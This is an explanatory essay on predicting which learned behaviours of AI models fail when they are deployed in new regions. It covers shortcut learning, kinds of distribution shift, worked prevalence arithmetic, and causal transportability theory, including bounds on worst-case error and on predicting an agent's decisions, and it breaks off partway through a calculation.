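# Predicting which learned behaviours fail when AI is deployed in new regions

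## What can change between one region and another

A machine-learning model learns from records that people collected in particular places, such as records of patients at a few hospitals or of roads in one country. Its developers then often release it in places that supplied none of those records. The source region is where the training data came from, and the target region is where people will use the model. Either can be a country, a city or a single hospital. Models often do worse in the target region, but some of what they have learned still works there. Developers would like to know before release which learned behaviours will fail.

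Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, tested an Oxford COVID-19 screening model at hospitals in England and Vietnam. The model used vital signs and routine blood tests to estimate whether a patient had the virus. It was trained on 114,957 pre-pandemic visits to Oxford's hospitals and 701 visits by patients who tested positive. The team measured its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 at four English hospital groups, including Oxford's, but only 0.577 at an infectious-disease hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 at one in Hanoi. The team had set the alarm threshold to catch 85% of infected patients. In Hanoi the model's flags did not help identify infected patients, because it flagged 83% of those who had COVID-19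 and 84% of those who did not.

The English and Vietnamese patients differed in several ways at once. Between 4% and 12% of the English patients had COVID-19, compared with 75% and 65% in the two Vietnamese groups. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and those without COVID-19 typically had some other infection. Yang and colleagues note that COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a fractured leg. Some haemoglobin readings were also so low that somebody may have entered them in the wrong unit. The result is therefore weaker evidence about Vietnam than it looks, since the model might also have failed in an intensive-care ward for infectious diseases in Birmingham.

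### What accuracy leaves open

A learned behaviour is a regularity in how a trained system responds to inputs. A chest X-ray model gives a high pneumonia score to images with a certain kind of shadow; a chatbot declines a certain kind of request. Training produced the regularity and no engineer wrote it down, so nobody can look up what it depends on. (Engineers' own choices can fail abroad too. The Drive reported in 2017 that hopping kangaroos confused the animal detection in Volvo's self-driving cars, a weakness in the tracking design that tests with level-footed Swedish moose had hidden.)

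High accuracy on data that resembles the training data does not show which rule a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that problem: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to go by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the objects moved. More test pictures with the old layout could not have revealed which rule it was using, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

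A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Shortcuts matter for geography because data can contain signs of where it was collected. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was at that hospital. The classifier had learned little about pneumonia itself, and it did surprisingly badly at new hospitals.

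D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that a given dataset does not always produce the same shortcut, so developers cannot rely on studying it once. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, identical except for some random starting values. On a type of camera absent from the training data, AUC varied more between copies than it did on the standard test. Two of the copies also differed in calibration on this camera, although their calibration was nearly identical on the familiar ones. (If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them turn out to be ill.) The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a statistical test suggested that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

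D'Amour and colleagues' other hospital example is more relevant to differences between places. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from patient records scored similarly on ordinary test data. The team then altered the records by shifting the time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing of blood tests depends partly on staffing and doctors' rounds, which may differ between hospitals. On the altered records, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions to very different degrees, and mostly at different points in different patients' stays. In a preliminary check, a version trained without timestamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model didn't need them to be accurate there. The team did not test the models at a second hospital, but the results show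 how much variation an ordinary test can miss.

In machine learning, a domain is a group of data with a common origin, such as one hospital or one type of camera. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data from domains that differ from it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that developers cannot use in-distribution results to identify the model that will do best out of distribution unless they add assumptions.

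### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Those assumptions concern how the target region differs from the source. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the outcome.

Covariate shift, or X shift, is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs, while P(*y*|*x*), the relation between input and outcome, stays the same. Patient age can shift in this way, because some regions have much older populations than others. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a fracture classifier trained on data from younger patients. On older patients it lost much of its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom a test correctly clears. Presumably fractures do not differ in kind with age, and the training data just included few older patients. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two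 ways such a change can hurt performance. If the target region has more of the cases that the model already handled poorly, reweighting the existing data may be enough. If it has cases that the training data barely covered, someone may have to collect and label new ones.

Under conditional shift, or Y|X shift, the probability of an outcome given the same input differs between regions. Local treatment practices can cause this, for example in a model that predicts from a patient's record whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* lists prescribing practices and laboratory procedures among the reasons such models may lose accuracy at other hospitals. If doctors in the target region have prescribed one drug heavily for years, patients there may carry resistant strains far more often than source-region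 patients with identical records. More records from the source region would not help, because they lack the variable that matters. Cai and colleagues suggest adding such variables or gathering outcome data in the target region. Causal theorists use graphs called selection diagrams to mark which mechanisms may differ between two regions.

Label shift means that outcomes become more or less common while each outcome still produces the same kinds of input, so P(*y*) changes and P(*x*|*y*) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) considers this assumption reasonable where the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. When flu becomes more prevalent, a cough is more likely to mean flu, although flu produces the same cough as before. Label shift therefore changes P(*y*|*x*) as well, unless the input fully determines the outcome, and a method built for pure covariate shift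 will then give wrong results.

Authors do not agree on these names. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(*x*|*y*), such as a tumour that looks different on another scanner, and calls a change in P(*y*|*x*) "concept shift".

Moving a system to a new region mixes these kinds of change, and some changes don't fit neatly into any of them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) gives new scanners and different labelling policies their own categories. The kinds are also harder to tell apart than to define. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics and a change in prevalence can affect a model's outputs in similar ways, yet the usual fix for either one can fail when the other is present. Which kind reduces accuracy the most in practice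 is an empirical question.

### One test at two prevalences

Label shift is the easiest to follow in numbers. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity, and give it to 1,000 people in a region where 10% have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Where only 2% have the disease, it flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, about 15.5%. For prevalence π the general formula is

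$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

The model is unchanged, and its AUC is the same in both regions because AUC compares ill people with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. But the model is no longer calibrated, because a stated risk of 50% after a flag is correct in one region and overstates the risk threefold in the other. The stated risk can be corrected with arithmetic. The odds of illness before the test fall from 1:9 to 1:49, so the odds after a flag shrink by the same factor, 9/49, from 1 to about 0.18, which is a probability of 15.5%.

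*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most common measures in medical imaging, depend on prevalence. Accuracy stays at 90% in this example only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. F1, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity, drops from 0.64 to 0.26.

In Vietnam, the model's AUC was near 0.5, which means its scores no longer separated infected from uninfected patients. Rescaling the probabilities cannot fix this. Higher prevalence alone does not explain the result, because it would have raised the positive predictive value and left the AUC unchanged.

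### Whether, by how much, and for whom

Someone who asks whether a model will work in a new region may want to know whether its performance will fall, how far it will fall, or which behaviours will fail for which people. Researchers can answer some of these questions better than others.

Performance will probably fall somewhat in a new region. All six models in the radiology review did worse on outside data. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* reports that medical AI was 82.9% accurate in the country or city where it was developed and 74.1% accurate elsewhere, while clinicians scored 77.3% and 76.3% respectively. The two AI figures come from different groups of patients, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy any one model lost. Still, clinicians did about as well in both settings, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not simply harder.

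The size of the drop in performance is much less predictable. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of childhood anaemia on one held-out country at a time and found only a modest loss. AUC in the held-out countries ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, highest in Guatemala and lowest in Ghana and Liberia. These models had little predictive ability to begin with, whereas the Oxford model had more and lost nearly all of it. Predicting only that a model will do "somewhat worse" in a new region would cover both cases, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the model there.

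An acceptable average score in a new region can hide failures. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which a model for triaging maternal health risks, trained on Asian data, fell from an AUC of 0.964 to 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated and observed risk, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, AUC was 0.581 and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. The confidence interval for that group's AUC runs from 0.43 to 0.73, so the true figure could be anywhere from no better than chance to mediocre. Performance in Nigeria also depended on the training data. Models trained on one public dataset reached an AUC of 0.920, while models trained on another reached only 0.816.

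### What the developer has to go on

How much a developer can forecast depends on what data they have from the target region before release. Without any, they have only the source data, general knowledge of the target region and a causal argument for what should carry over. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) write in *OT on the Map* that no principled method exists for determining when a transfer between regions will succeed. They propose measuring the distance between regions using geographic information, which requires no data on the task itself. In their experiments, this distance predicted how hard a transfer would be.

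A developer can use unlabelled target data, meaning inputs without outcomes, to check directly whether the mix of inputs has changed. If they assume that only prevalence has changed, they can also estimate prevalence from this data. Suppose the 90/90 test flags 11.6% of people in a new region. Under that assumption, prevalence must be 2%, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) turns this reasoning into a general method. But the test would also flag 11.6% if prevalence were still 10% and a new scanner cut the false alarm rate to about 3%, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which explanation is correct.

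Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate the target error by weighting each source error by how common that kind of case is in the target region. Ulichney and Coston (2026) build on this idea in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. The approach requires that the source data cover the kinds of case found in the target, and that P(*y*|*x*) be the same in both regions. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the second condition cannot be tested directly from the data.

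Labelled data from the target region removes most of the guesswork, because the developer can measure performance and often improve it. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on some of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City, AUC there rose from 0.577 to 0.707, and in Hanoi from 0.515 to 0.653. But labels are expensive, and a sample large enough to estimate an average accurately may give little information about a subgroup, as the Nigerian glucose figures show. The labels may also be unrepresentative, because hospitals often learn outcomes only for the patients whom doctors chose to test or follow up, as Ulichney and Coston point out. Labels also go out of date. *From bedside to bench* holds that no clinical tool is ever "fully validated", because populations and care practices keep changing after the test.

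## What causal theory can establish before release

A developer with no outcome data from the target region needs an argument for what will carry over, and causal theory makes such arguments precise. The developer writes down which processes produced the source data and which of them may work differently in the target region. It is then a mathematical question whether those assumptions and the available data determine the quantity of interest there, such as the benefit of a treatment or the error rate of a model.

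The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim built much of this theory, mainly with medical and social experiments in mind. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers readily list threats to generalising a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so, because explicit assumptions invite criticism.

### Mechanisms, interventions and selection diagrams

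A structural causal model consists of variables and one equation for each of them. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Suppose older people seek a treatment more often than younger people, and age also affects how well the treatment works. With *z* for age, *x* for treatment, *y* for the outcome and *u* for background factors, the model is

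$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)$$

Analysts don't need to know the functions themselves. They usually know only which variables appear in each equation, and they draw this as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. When they leave out an arrow, they are claiming that one variable has no direct influence on another.

Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, so one can change while the rest stay the same. The do-operator relies on this. The operation do(*x*) replaces the equation for treatment with a fixed value and keeps the other equations, much as experimenters do when they assign treatment at random. P(*y*|do(*x*)) describes outcomes if everybody received *x*, whereas P(*y*|*x*) describes outcomes among the people who received it in ordinary practice. The two differ in this example because the people who ordinarily take the treatment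 are older.

Pearl and Bareinboim compare two regions using a selection diagram, a causal graph with added nodes marked S that point to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the regions. Leaving out an S node is a strong assumption, because it means the variable's mechanism is the same in both regions. An analyst who knows nothing about the target region has to put an S node on every variable, and then nothing learned in the source region carries over.

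### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's standard example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. The trial gives the treatment's effect at each age. New York has ordinary population data but no trial. The selection diagram has arrows from age to treatment and outcome, and from treatment to outcome, plus one S node pointing at age.

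Asterisks mark quantities in the target region, and *s*\* means that S is set to that region. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, derive the target effect as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid s^*) \\
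&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the target population by age. The second drops *s*\* from the outcome term, on the assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The third follows because treatment does not change anybody's age, and the fourth only changes the notation. The result is a transport formula whose first factor comes from the trial and whose second comes from New York's population data.

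The second line is justified when the graph meets a separation condition. After every arrow into X is deleted, as randomisation would do, Z and X together must block every path between S and Y. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it. The exception is a variable at which two arrows on the path meet. The path is already blocked there, and holding that variable or something it causes fixed unblocks it. In the age example, the only path runs from S through age to the outcome, so holding age fixed blocks it.

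Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points in young people and by 10 in old people. If the source region has equal numbers of each, the average effect there is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points. In a target region where 80% of people are young, it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. We can calculate this without testing the drug in the target region.

Demographers have reweighted by age for more than a century, so the arithmetic is old. The theory adds a way to tell when it is wrong. Suppose nobody recorded age, but everyone took a reading test, and in the source region the young all scored low and the old all scored high. The trial then shows an effect of 2 among low scorers and 10 among high scorers. In the target region 80% of people score low. If that is because 80% are young, the answer is still 3.6. But perhaps the ages are the same as in the source region and many older people there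 never learned to read well. Reading skill has no influence on how the drug works, so the average effect is 6, as before, and reweighting by test score would give the wrong answer. (The low scorers in this region would include many older people and have an average effect of 5, not 2.)

The recorded data can be identical in these two cases, so an analyst has to know why the scores differ. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude from examples like this that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

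The formula changes again if the treatment affects Z. For example, a drug might act partly through cholesterol, and two regions might differ only in how cholesterol responds to it. The correct weights are then P\*(*z*|*x*), the distribution of cholesterol levels among people in the target region who take the drug, not among its whole population. This works only if no unmeasured factor influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol.

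### When no formula exists

Sometimes the assumptions and data do not determine the answer. The smallest diagram where this happens has a treatment X that affects an outcome Y, a hidden factor U that affects both, and an S node pointing at Y. It appears in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013).

Their proof constructs two models that agree on everything the analyst can observe. In a drug example, half the people have a hidden trait, and in ordinary practice those with the trait take the drug and nobody else does. In the source region, people recover if they have the trait or take the drug, but not if both are true. So nobody recovers in ordinary practice, and half recover in a trial that gives everyone the drug. Both models share all of this.

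The two models differ in the target region. In one, the rule is reversed, and people recover when they have both the trait and the drug, or neither. In the other, everyone recovers regardless of trait or drug. Ordinary records from the target region look the same under both models, since everyone in them recovers. But if a health ministry gave the drug to everybody, half would recover under the first model and all would recover under the second. No calculation from the source records, the source trial and the target records can determine whether that recovery rate would be 50% or 100%.

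Without the hidden trait, the problem would be easy, because P\*(*y*|do(*x*)) would equal P\*(*y*|*x*), which can be estimated from the target region's own records. Hidden causes can also invalidate the age formula. If an unmeasured factor influences both Z and the outcome Y, conditioning on Z opens a path from S through that factor to Y. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2016 paper gives this as another case with no solution.

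Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their 2013 algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, which an earlier procedure of theirs did not always do. Because of this completeness result, an analyst who gets no formula from the algorithm knows that none exists. The algorithm breaks a diagram into groups of variables linked by hidden common causes. For each group, it checks whether the source trial supplies the missing term and, if not, whether target records do. When both checks fail, it returns the part of the diagram responsible.

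A failure therefore results from the assumptions and the kinds of data available, and larger samples of the same kinds will not change it. The analyst has to measure another variable, run an experiment in the target region or defend a stronger assumption. A success produces a formula that shows which data to collect. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's more intricate diagrams, the analyst does not need to measure two of the variables. Several source regions can also yield an answer together when no smaller set of them would, which is encouraging for developers with data from many hospitals.

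### From treatment effects to error rates

Developers of predictive models mostly want to know an error rate. The same reasoning applies, since the error rate is an average over the target population. Under covariate shift the analogue of the transport formula is

$$R^*(h) = \sum_{x,y} L(y, h(x))\, P(y \mid x)\, P^*(x)$$

where *h* is the model, *x* now stands for its inputs and *L* is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the reweighting that Ulichney and Coston build on. Selection diagrams can express many other patterns of change.

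A predictive model is in one respect harder to transport than a trial result. Randomisation overrides local habits about who receives a treatment, so an S node that points only at treatment does not prevent the treatment's effect from being transported. A model trained on ordinary hospital records, however, has learned from those habits and may depend on them.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how differently three classifiers can behave on the same problem. Its artificial example has ten yes-or-no causes. The outcome Y is 1 when an odd number of the causes are present, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A variable W records whether this reversal has happened. The record is wrong 1% of the time in one source domain and 2% in the other, but 50% of the time in the target, so it is uninformative there.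 Another variable, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The frequencies of the causes also differ between domains.

| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(These are the errors that Jalaldoust and colleagues report. Their stated settings imply about 1%, 2% and 50% for the classifier that uses W, and about 5% throughout for the one that uses Z, which changes nothing in the argument.)

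A developer who picked the model that was most accurate on source data would choose the one that uses W, and that model would do no better than a coin toss in the target region. Testing on the second source domain would not help much, because W is still reliable there.

A common remedy is to predict the outcome only from its causes, on the theory that the mechanism producing the outcome is more stable than the things that happen to accompany it. Here, that keeps the error at 20% in all three domains. But the classifier that uses Z, which is not a cause of Y, makes about a fifth as many errors in the target region, because the mechanism that produces Z is the same in all three domains.

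This matters in medicine because symptoms and scan findings are effects of disease, and a rule that allowed only causes as features would discard most of what doctors use to diagnose. The example suggests asking of every feature, cause or effect, whether the process that generates it will change. But the example is invented, and it shows only that a stable effect can predict better than the causes. Experiments would have to show how often this happens in real data.

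### Bounding the worst case

In the three-classifier example, the readers know how W behaves in the target region. A developer would know at most that W might behave differently there, so they couldn't work out a single value for the error of the classifier that uses it. Jalaldoust and colleagues instead look for the highest error that classifier could have.

A quantity is partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram together give an upper bound on it that holds in every target region compatible with both. A hospital that can tolerate a 10% error rate, for example, can decide using a bound below 10%, without knowing whether the true rate is 4% or 7%.

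The calculation is easiest to see with one yes-or-no input X and a yes-or-no outcome Y. However complicated the real mechanism is, each person must respond in one of four ways: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y equals X, or Y is the opposite of X. Combined with the two possible values of X, this makes eight types of people, so eight proportions describe an entire region. The bound comes from a search over those proportions, in three steps:

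1. Require the proportions for each source region to reproduce the data from that region.
2. Wherever the diagram has no S node on a variable, require the proportions governing that variable to be the same in the source and target regions.
3. Among all the target regions that remain, find the one where the model's error is highest.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this maximum is a tight bound, so no smaller number would be safe. In one of their examples, the target region shares the mechanism for Y with one source and the mechanism for X with the other. The classifier they examine has errors of about 11% and 6% in the two sources, and its worst-case error in the target is 18%. They find that no other classifier has a lower worst-case error.

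A yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible response types, which is too many to enumerate. For larger problems, the team therefore represents each mechanism with a small neural network. If two regions share a mechanism, their networks for it have the same parameters. The team fits the source networks to the source data, then adjusts whatever the assumptions leave free in the target region to make the model's error as large as possible. The team uses exact transport formulas, where they exist, to fill in parts of the calculation beforehand.

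On the three-classifier problem, this search found a target region where the classifier using W was wrong 90% of the time, while the other two kept roughly their source performance. The true worst case is slightly worse, because the same diagram allows a region where W is almost always wrong, and the classifier would then err almost every time. The team puts the worst-case error for the Z classifier at 5%, but it could approach 10% if W and Y nearly always disagreed. The theorem guarantees the bound only if the search finds the maximum, and a search that stops before then underestimates the worst-case error.

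The team's image experiment trained classifiers to tell handwritten digits of five and above from lower ones, using coloured images. Colour matched the correct answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed that relation to change in the target. Ordinary training produced a classifier with a worst-case error of about 95%. The worst-case error was 90% for group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst of the source groups, and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict equally well in every source. In the worst case, all three did worse than guessing, which would give an error of 50%.

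Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bound to train a better model. Their procedure finds the worst target region for the current classifier, generates data from it, retrains on all the bad regions found so far, and repeats. On the digits, this reduced the worst-case error to about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. The team acknowledges that the comparison with the other methods is unfair, because they gave only their own procedure the information that colour was the unstable part. A developer with that information could also have converted the images to grey.

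They also tried predicting Alzheimer's disease at a hospital that had supplied no data and where blood pressure might arise differently. Classifiers that relied on blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, and one that relied on a symptom did better. The team simulated the patients from equations it had written. None of these experiments tests whether anyone can draw an accurate diagram for a real hospital.

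### Who draws the diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim say that their method assumes the analyst knows, at least qualitatively, where two populations may differ, and they admit that this demands more than drawing a causal graph for one population. In their 2013 paper, they suggest that algorithms for discovering causal structure from data might help where this knowledge is lacking. Data can also contradict a diagram, since each diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent. But such checks can't always settle which diagram is right. In the reading-test example, two diagrams with different transport formulas can fit the same records equally well. Before release, there may also be no records from the target region to check against.

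If the diagram is wrong, the formula still returns a number, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Suppose older people in the target region gain 5 points from the blood-pressure drug instead of 10, perhaps because many of them take another drug that interferes with it. The true average effect is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points, but the formula still gives 3.6. Similarly, if Z copied Y only half the time in the target region, the error of the classifier that looked safe would rise there from about 5% to about 25%, and a bound that assumed Z was stable would be invalid.

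Omitting a necessary S node is more dangerous than adding an unnecessary one, because the omission can make the bound false. An unnecessary S node allows for a difference that doesn't exist, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. A cautious developer will therefore add S nodes whenever in doubt, but with enough of them the worst-case error approaches 100% and can't inform any decision. The method's usefulness depends on how many mechanisms someone can confidently declare unchanged. That may be quite a few for the biology of a well-studied disease, but it is probably very few for the habits of doctors and record-keepers in an unfamiliar country.

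Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a causal diagram restricts their approach to a narrow class of problems, and that high-dimensional data such as images and text are difficult to reason about causally. The difficulty is in describing the inputs. The model itself can be opaque, because the diagram describes where the data come from and the bound is calculated using only the model's outputs. The digit experiment worked because colour was a single named variable and the team could generate realistic digits in either colour. In the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe, the equivalent variable was a metal token on the X-ray. Until a developer noticed the token, the diagram would have left it out and the bound would have missed the failure it was supposed to catch. Free text sent to a chatbot has far more such features, which nobody has listed.

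Other theorists use similar reasoning to bound the decisions of an agent in a new environment, which raises further problems of its own.

### Huitfeldt's objection

Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, accepts the mathematics of selection diagrams but makes a more basic criticism, that they require the wrong kind of knowledge. The approach carries over the outcomes of treated people from one population to another, so it must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the two. Nobody can list all the causes of heart disease, let alone measure them. Doctors have traditionally carried over the size of the effect instead, meaning the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people, which requires knowing only what changes that effect.

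Huitfeldt gives the example of a trial in men that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. On the selection-diagram approach, he says, scientists could not extend this finding to women without measuring every relevant cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. Scientists can avoid this fairly easily if they believe that homeopathy affects nobody's heart. They can then delete the arrow from treatment to outcome, which means the rate of heart disease among treated women is the same as it would be without treatment. But that belief is about a mechanism, and an average effect of zero in men doesn't prove it.

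His other example is harder to dismiss. In an imaginary trial in Russia, 1% of the people who do not play Russian roulette die within a year, and 18% of those who play once do. In Norway 0.5% of people die each year and nobody plays. What would happen if everyone there did? The answer depends on how one measures the effect:

| Measure assumed to be the same in both countries | Predicted deaths in Norway |
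|---|---|
| Risk ratio (risk if playing ÷ risk if not) | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 9.8% |
| Survival ratio (chance of surviving if playing ÷ if not) | 17.1% |
| Risk difference | 17.5% |

Anyone who knows how a revolver works expects a figure near 17%. Huitfeldt explains that the survival ratio, about 5/6, reflects the share of empty chambers, while the risk ratio of 18 has no such physical meaning. He makes the same point about a drug that raises the yearly risk of an allergic reaction from 1% to 2%. For a patient with a severe peanut allergy whose risk is already 10%, a constant risk ratio predicts 20% and a constant survival ratio predicts 10.9%. The lower figure is far more plausible if the drug allergy has nothing to do with peanuts.

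Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply with Huitfeldt's own example, moved to Los Angeles and New York. In their version, 1% of people in Los Angeles die without playing and 17.5% die if they play, while New York's ordinary death rate is 5%. They agree that the simplest selection diagram, with an S node pointing at death, gives no formula. They then split the causes of death in two. Poor health H may differ between the cities, so it gets an S node. Bad luck with the gun, B, does not. A person dies if they are in fatally poor health, or if they play and have bad luck:

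$$Y = H \lor (X \land B)$$

The game therefore kills the same share in both cities of those who would otherwise have survived. In Los Angeles that share is (17.5% − 1%) / 99% = 1/6. In New York, 5% die anyway and the game kills a sixth of the other 95%, so total mortality is 5% + 95%/6 = 20.8%.

A constant survival ratio gives the same answer, so the two sides agree. Cinelli and Pearl explicitly require that health and luck are independent, that revolvers have the same number of chambers in both cities, and that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. If a treatment might save some people and kill others, the survival ratio may not carry over, but their theorem still gives bounds as long as the share saved and the share killed are the same in both places. With the numbers above, the bounds are 16.8% and 20.8%. They also extend the method to trials from several regions and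 apply it to the effect of vitamin A on child mortality.

Huitfeldt is right that the standard diagrams miss conclusions that ordinary knowledge supports. Pearl and Bareinboim had already called their results a worst-case analysis in 2014, because they assume nothing about how causes combine, and had said that stronger assumptions would support more conclusions. The same qualification applies to the completeness results, where "no formula exists" means that none exists without such assumptions. But the reply does not show where the extra knowledge will come from when the mechanism is less familiar than a revolver. Cinelli and Pearl expressly leave aside how scientists learn an equation like the one above.

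The choice of scale also affects predictive models. With the earlier 90/90 test, a flag made illness five times as likely in the first region. A developer who assumed the same risk ratio in the second would tell flagged patients that their risk was 10% when it was 15.5%. Under label shift, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of illness stays constant. If the target region's scanner also produced more false alarms, neither measure would carry over.

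## How far an agent's past behaviour fixes its choices elsewhere

The bounds in the previous section apply to a model whose outputs the developer can compute for any input, so only its error rate in the target region is unknown. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, may also choose differently when circumstances change. A system that recommends treatments might recommend something different once it has data showing that all its new patients take a certain drug. Its developer then has to predict both the recommendation and its result.

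Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that someone who has watched an agent in one environment can often infer very little about its decisions in another, even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer has unlimited data.

### Grounding and predictability

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as if it had an internal world model, specifically a structural causal model, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a measured outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient recovers. They call the probabilities in the model the agent's beliefs, but make no claim about how the system works internally.

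Another assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision it could take there. This may be reasonable for an agent that learned there by trial and error. A grounded agent can still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed another part of the environment, because its own decisions never tested that.

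The observer knows the same probabilities but not the rest of the agent's model, so must consider every model that fits them. In each model, the preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second in the new environment. If the gap is positive in every model, the agent will not take the second decision. An agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if an observer can rule out all but one, so the two definitions are equivalent when there are only two decisions.

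### The blood-pressure example

Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The developers want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that ensures good blood pressure. A new region where doctors routinely prescribe that drug would pose the same problem.

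Here are two world models the AI might have. Each divides patients into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. The last three columns show which treatments work.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | In training (both models) | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | poor | 1 | neither | 0 |
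| 3 | poor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | 1 | 0 |
| *Recovery with treatment 0* | | *40%* | *20%* | *80%* |
| *Recovery with treatment 1* | | *60%* | *80%* | *40%* |

The models are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is good anyway, but differ for the rest. The AI would choose treatment 1 with model A and treatment 0 with model B. Nothing in the training data favours either model.

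The general bounds come from the same division of patients. For the 40% with good blood pressure, the second drug changes nothing, so the training results still hold: treatment 1 cures all of them and treatment 0 cures half, which is 40% and 20% of all patients. For the other 60%, each treatment might cure everyone or no one. The expected utility of treatment 1 therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and that of treatment 0 between 0.2 and 0.8. To find the lowest possible preference gap, subtract the best case of one treatment from the worst case of the other:

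$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \Delta_{1>0} &= 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4 \\
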